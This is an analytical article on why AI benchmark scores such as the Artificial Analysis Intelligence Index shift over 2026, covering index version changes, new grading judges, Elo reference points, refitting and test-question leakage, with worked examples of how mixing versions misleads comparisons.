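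Since June, Artificial Analysis has published the average cost, time and output tokens per task beside each Intelligence Index score. These averages let readers compare models at similar cost, but they don't show what share of failures came from reaching a limit. An evaluator could report that share with almost no extra work, because its logs already record how each run ended.

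## When the score was taken

An index score can change even when the model and its settings stay the same. On 7 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 60.2, according to a copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Another copy, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), gives 61 and 60 for late May and adds the effort levels, max and xhigh. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis listed scores of 56 and 55 for the same models at the same effort levels. Between 7 and 16 June, the company replaced v4.0 of the index with v4.1.

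Opus 4.8's score has fallen further since. After its successor came out in July, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)* listed it at 42. That score must come from v4.2 or later, but the exact version is unclear. Many older models have no score on v5.0, the newest version. In a snapshot from 2 November, Raschka (2026) matched 87 models to pages on the company's website and found v5.0 totals for only 15.

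### Nine versions in eleven months

The Artificial Analysis version history lists nine versions between January and November 2026, four of them from September.

| Version | Tests | Weights | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0, January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt replaced MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 | 25% for each of four categories | Two judge models replaced later, after their developer retired them |
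| v4.1, June | Newer versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and a customer-service test; IFBench (following instructions) removed | Agents 34%, Coding 24%, Science 24%, General 18% | Panel of three judges for GDPval-AA |
| v4.1.1, August | Update of the customer-service test | Same | One new grader for three tests |
| v4.2, September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added; GPQA Diamond removed | Agents 30%, Coding 20%, Science 20%, General 30% | Longer time limit for SciCode; corrected answer key for AA-LCR (long documents) |
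| v4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA replaced older tests | Same | New judges in v4.3.1, Crowd-BT ratings in v4.3.2 |
| v5.0, October | FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond added; GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and the full Humanity's Last Exam removed | 25% for each category | CritPt reduced to its hard subset |
| v5.0.1, November | Same | Same | CritPt regraded |

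Only four of January's ten tests still count toward the score, all in revised form: AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. VentureBeat noted that the three tests the company dropped in January had long appeared in AI companies' marketing.

While v4.0 of its index was current, Artificial Analysis removed a few Terminal-Bench tasks that depended on outside resources, updated the GDPval-AA ratings after fixing rare software failures, and changed two judges. Two scores labelled v4.0 may therefore come from slightly different tests, so a reader needs the date as well as the version to know how a score was calculated.

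### Harder tests lower scores unevenly

If an evaluator replaces one test with another of the same weight w, the index changes by

w × (new result − old result)

If the test has a 10% weight in the index, a model that scored 80% on the old test and 40% on the new one loses 4 index points. A stronger model that goes from 85% to 60% loses only 2.5. The harder test widens the gap between them, which is why it was introduced.

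The two large revisions in early September had this effect. The table compares scores from August and the first days of September with those Artificial Analysis published for v4.3.

| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
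| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

Scores fell by 13 points on average, but subtracting 13 from an old score doesn't reliably give the new one. It would put Astra at 48 instead of 53 and DeepSeek at 40 instead of 36. Revisions don't always lower scores, either. Astra's score went back up to 57 on v5.

### An update one day after a launch

Artificial Analysis released v4.2 on 4 September, one day after GPT-6 Astra's launch. Astra had tied with GPT-5.6 Sol under the previous version, but led it by 4 points under the new one. Revising a test just after a surprising result invites suspicion that the result prompted the revision. The changes may all be improvements, but if an evaluator looks for faults only when a ranking seems wrong, the ranking will drift towards what people already believe.

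Artificial Analysis had already responded to part of this. It said it had been preparing the changes for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during the recent launches, but released some early because the best models were improving so quickly. The changes also had reasons unrelated to Astra, such as the saturation of GPQA Diamond.

The two added tests explain only part of Astra's gain. On AA-Briefcase, it was about 85 Elo points ahead of Sol, worth 0.6 index points at the current conversion. On GDP.pdf, it led by 33.2% to 28.2%, worth another 0.5 index points. The other 3 points or so must come from the changes in weights and grading and from the removal of GPQA Diamond. One of those changes halved the weight of GDPval-AA, on which Astra did worse than Sol.

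A fixed update schedule would address the suspicion better than an explanation. The company could also publish scores on the old and new versions side by side for a few months, though this would require more tests.

### New judges and new reference points

In v4.1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience with GPT-5.6 Luna. The old graders included GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The update also adopted a corrected grader for the customer-service test, because the previous one had wrongly failed some runs where the model recovered from a problem.

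Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The four affected tests made up 44% of the index, so its results on them must have risen by an average of about 6 percentage points (2.7/0.44). Most models' scores can be compared across such a patch, but a model whose answers the old graders often misjudged can move by more than the usual gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

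Scores can also change because of how the test is given to the model. On 4 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2%. Five days later, Artificial Analysis reported 31% and 27%. Between those dates, it had changed how it resizes page images that are too large for a provider. That may explain the lower scores, but with 100 tasks, a fresh run could also produce the difference by chance.

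Elo ratings can also change when the evaluator changes the reference point. Claude Opus 4.8 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1,890 at its launch in May, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the new version of the test in June, its rating was 1,638. The company had set human expert performance to 1,000, and by late September it had switched to yet another anchor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600.

Changing only the reference point would leave the gaps between models unchanged. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 stayed about the same, at 121 points before and 107 after, but Claude Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 42 points to 180, which raises its expected win rate from 56% to 74%. The company had also introduced new judges, a better-equipped working environment and a higher turn limit, so the new version measured something slightly different.

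A rating frozen in the index can come to differ from the live one. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 an AA-Briefcase rating of 1,720 in July, and the live leaderboard showed 1,653 in early December. If the index still used the July rating, Opus 5's total would be 0.5 points higher than with the live rating. The real difference is probably smaller, because the index now uses ratings from the method introduced in September.

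### Refitting moves old models too

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change even if the model isn't retested. Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so new results for other models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore the model's score.

If new data lower the estimated difficulty of a benchmark by 4 points, a model's result on it implies a capability 4 points lower. The model's ECI would then fall by about 1 point if it had four equally weighted scores, or by 0.2 if it had 20. Recently released models have the fewest scores, so their ECIs are the most likely to change. Their ECIs may also tend to fall, since Ho and colleagues found that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks at first.

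Epoch AI describes the shifts as slight. In Anthropic's internal version, refitting lowered Claude Opus 5 by 1.4 points and Claude Mythos 5 by 1.8 between two reports. Epoch AI may also revise the two anchors, which would change every score at once.

Refitting has an advantage over replacing tests because it keeps old and new models on one scale after each update, so readers can compare scores taken on the same day. Comparing a score recorded in spring with one taken from the website in autumn is a mistake.

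### Claude Fable 5 in June and July

Claude Fable 5 shows how many of these changes can affect one model within weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released the model. Artificial Analysis scored it at 64.9 on v4.0, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for requests that triggered safeguards |
| 10–15 June | Arena added it to six leaderboards |
| 16 June | Artificial Analysis scored it at 60 on v4.1 and noted that it was "currently unavailable" |
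| 12 July | Arena recalculated its scores on the code, vision, document and search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards |
| 17 July | Artificial Analysis again listed it first, with 60 |
| September | It scored 50 on v4.3 |

Fable 5's score fell from 64.9 to 60 when the index moved to a new version a week after launch. Other models fell by similar amounts, so the drop is not evidence that Fable 5 had got worse. During the outage, Fable 5 still ranked first, but customers couldn't use it, and the best model available to them was Opus 4.8.

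The fallback makes "the same model" harder to define. Anthropic expected the fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in 9% of tasks on Humanity's Last Exam. If Anthropic adjusted the safeguards, Opus 4.8 would write a different share of the answers, and the score could change even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

If the model returned to service around 1 July with different safeguards, the June votes would describe a different product, which might explain why Arena discarded them and set its cut-off at that date. But Arena's changelog gives no reason, and the four leaderboards didn't include the main text ranking, where a change to the model should also have mattered. A fault in Arena's connection to the model could also explain the decision. The record shows which votes Arena counted but doesn't establish that Anthropic changed the model. The July score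 of 60 from Artificial Analysis (2026) doesn't settle the question either, because the company may have carried over its June result.

### Early access and changed models

Developers often give evaluators access before a launch. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 and all five effort levels of Claude Opus 5 before release. Early access lets an evaluator publish a careful score on the first day, but the evaluator is testing a service that few people are using yet. Once customers arrive, the same model may respond more slowly, which matters on tests with time limits, and the developer may have changed its safeguards. If an evaluator starts on launch day instead, providers' early bugs tend to lower a new model's first scores.

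A model's first votes can also be unrepresentative. In May 2026, Arena updated the rating of the image model gpt-image-2 to reflect the site's "full user base", which implies that the launch rating came from a narrower group.

Developers sometimes update a model but barely change its name. In summer 2026, DeepSeek released new versions of V4 Flash and V4 Pro, whose names differ from the old ones by a date at the end. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, quotes DeepSeek as saying the new Flash has "substantially enhanced agentic capabilities". Arena listed the new Pro with its date on the code leaderboard on 14 August. Five days later, it added "deepseek-v4-pro-high", without a date, to the text and agent leaderboards.

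Between June and September, "DeepSeek V4 Pro" at maximum effort scored 52, 44, 53 and then 36 on the Intelligence Index. The drops from 52 to 44 and from 53 to 36 came with new versions of the index. Most of the rise from 44 to 53 probably came from the new model, because the regrading in August moved few scores by more than a point. Without the index version and the model's date, a reader would think that one model had got worse, then better, then worse again.

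### Test questions that leak

An unchanged test can become easier over time. Once its questions and answers are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, so a new model may reproduce a memorized solution to a problem that an older model had to work out. In that case, the older model's score is still valid, but comparing it with the new model's score is not.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Astra might have learned about those vulnerabilities in training, so for its release OpenAI built another version of the benchmark from vulnerabilities that became known between June and August 2026. Astra's stated knowledge ends in April 2026, so it should not have seen them.

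Fresh questions help, but they are few. Suppose a model solves 80% of 50 old questions and 60% of 50 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.089

or 9 percentage points, so the gap of 20 points only just passes the usual 95% test. It could also mean that the new questions are harder. To rule that out, the evaluator can give both sets to an older model that can't have seen either. If the older model does equally well on both, leakage becomes the likelier explanation.

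Singh and colleagues ran a training experiment with Arena prompts in 2025, and their results suggest that familiar questions can raise a score. In 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks because their solutions had been published.

The Intelligence Index raised the weight of private tests from about 20% in v4.1 to 45% in v4.3, which provides a rough check for leakage. If leakage had inflated some models' scores, those models should have lost the most. DeepSeek's 17-point fall is consistent with leakage, but equally consistent with the new tasks being harder for a weaker model. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came third on the private tasks of AutomationBench-AA with 62.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so public test questions alone don't explain the scores of open-weight models as a group.

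### One gap, measured four ways

Mixing versions does the most damage to claims about trends, such as the common claim about how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. In June 2026, the best closed model available to customers was Claude Opus 4.8, and the best open-weight model was MiniMax M3 (level with DeepSeek V4 Pro on v4.1). Opus 4.8 and M3 each have scores on v4.0 and v4.1, taken nine days apart, so there are four possible gaps between them.

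| | MiniMax M3 on v4.0: 54.7 | MiniMax M3 on v4.1: 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on v4.0: 61.4 | 6.7 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on v4.1: 56 | 1.3 | 12 |

The gaps of 6.7 and 12 each compare two models on the same version. The other two gaps are meaningless because they mix versions, but someone could easily produce them by copying one score from an old article and the other from the website. With the same four numbers, one writer could report that open-weight models had almost caught up and another that they were far behind.

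The two valid gaps don't form a trend either, because they compare the same two models on different tests. The rise from 6.7 to 12 in nine days is therefore not evidence that open-weight models fell much further behind.

Within v4.1, open-weight models made real gains on Fable 5. On 16 June, Fable 5 scored 60 and the best open-weight models scored 44. On 17 July, Fable 5 still scored 60, while Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis counts as open-weight, scored 57. The gap shrank from 16 points to 3 in a month. Someone who took the June open-weight score from v4.0 instead would have seen a rise from 54.7 to 57 and missed most of the progress.

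Mixing versions can hide the whole field's progress in the same way. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows that the best score on v4.0 in January was GPT-5.2's 51. In June it was Fable 5's 64.9, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 led v5 with 65. Plotted on one line, these scores seem to show rapid improvement until June and then none for five months. But Fable 5's score had already dropped to 50 on v4.3. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 on that version, and Fable 5.2 came out after that.
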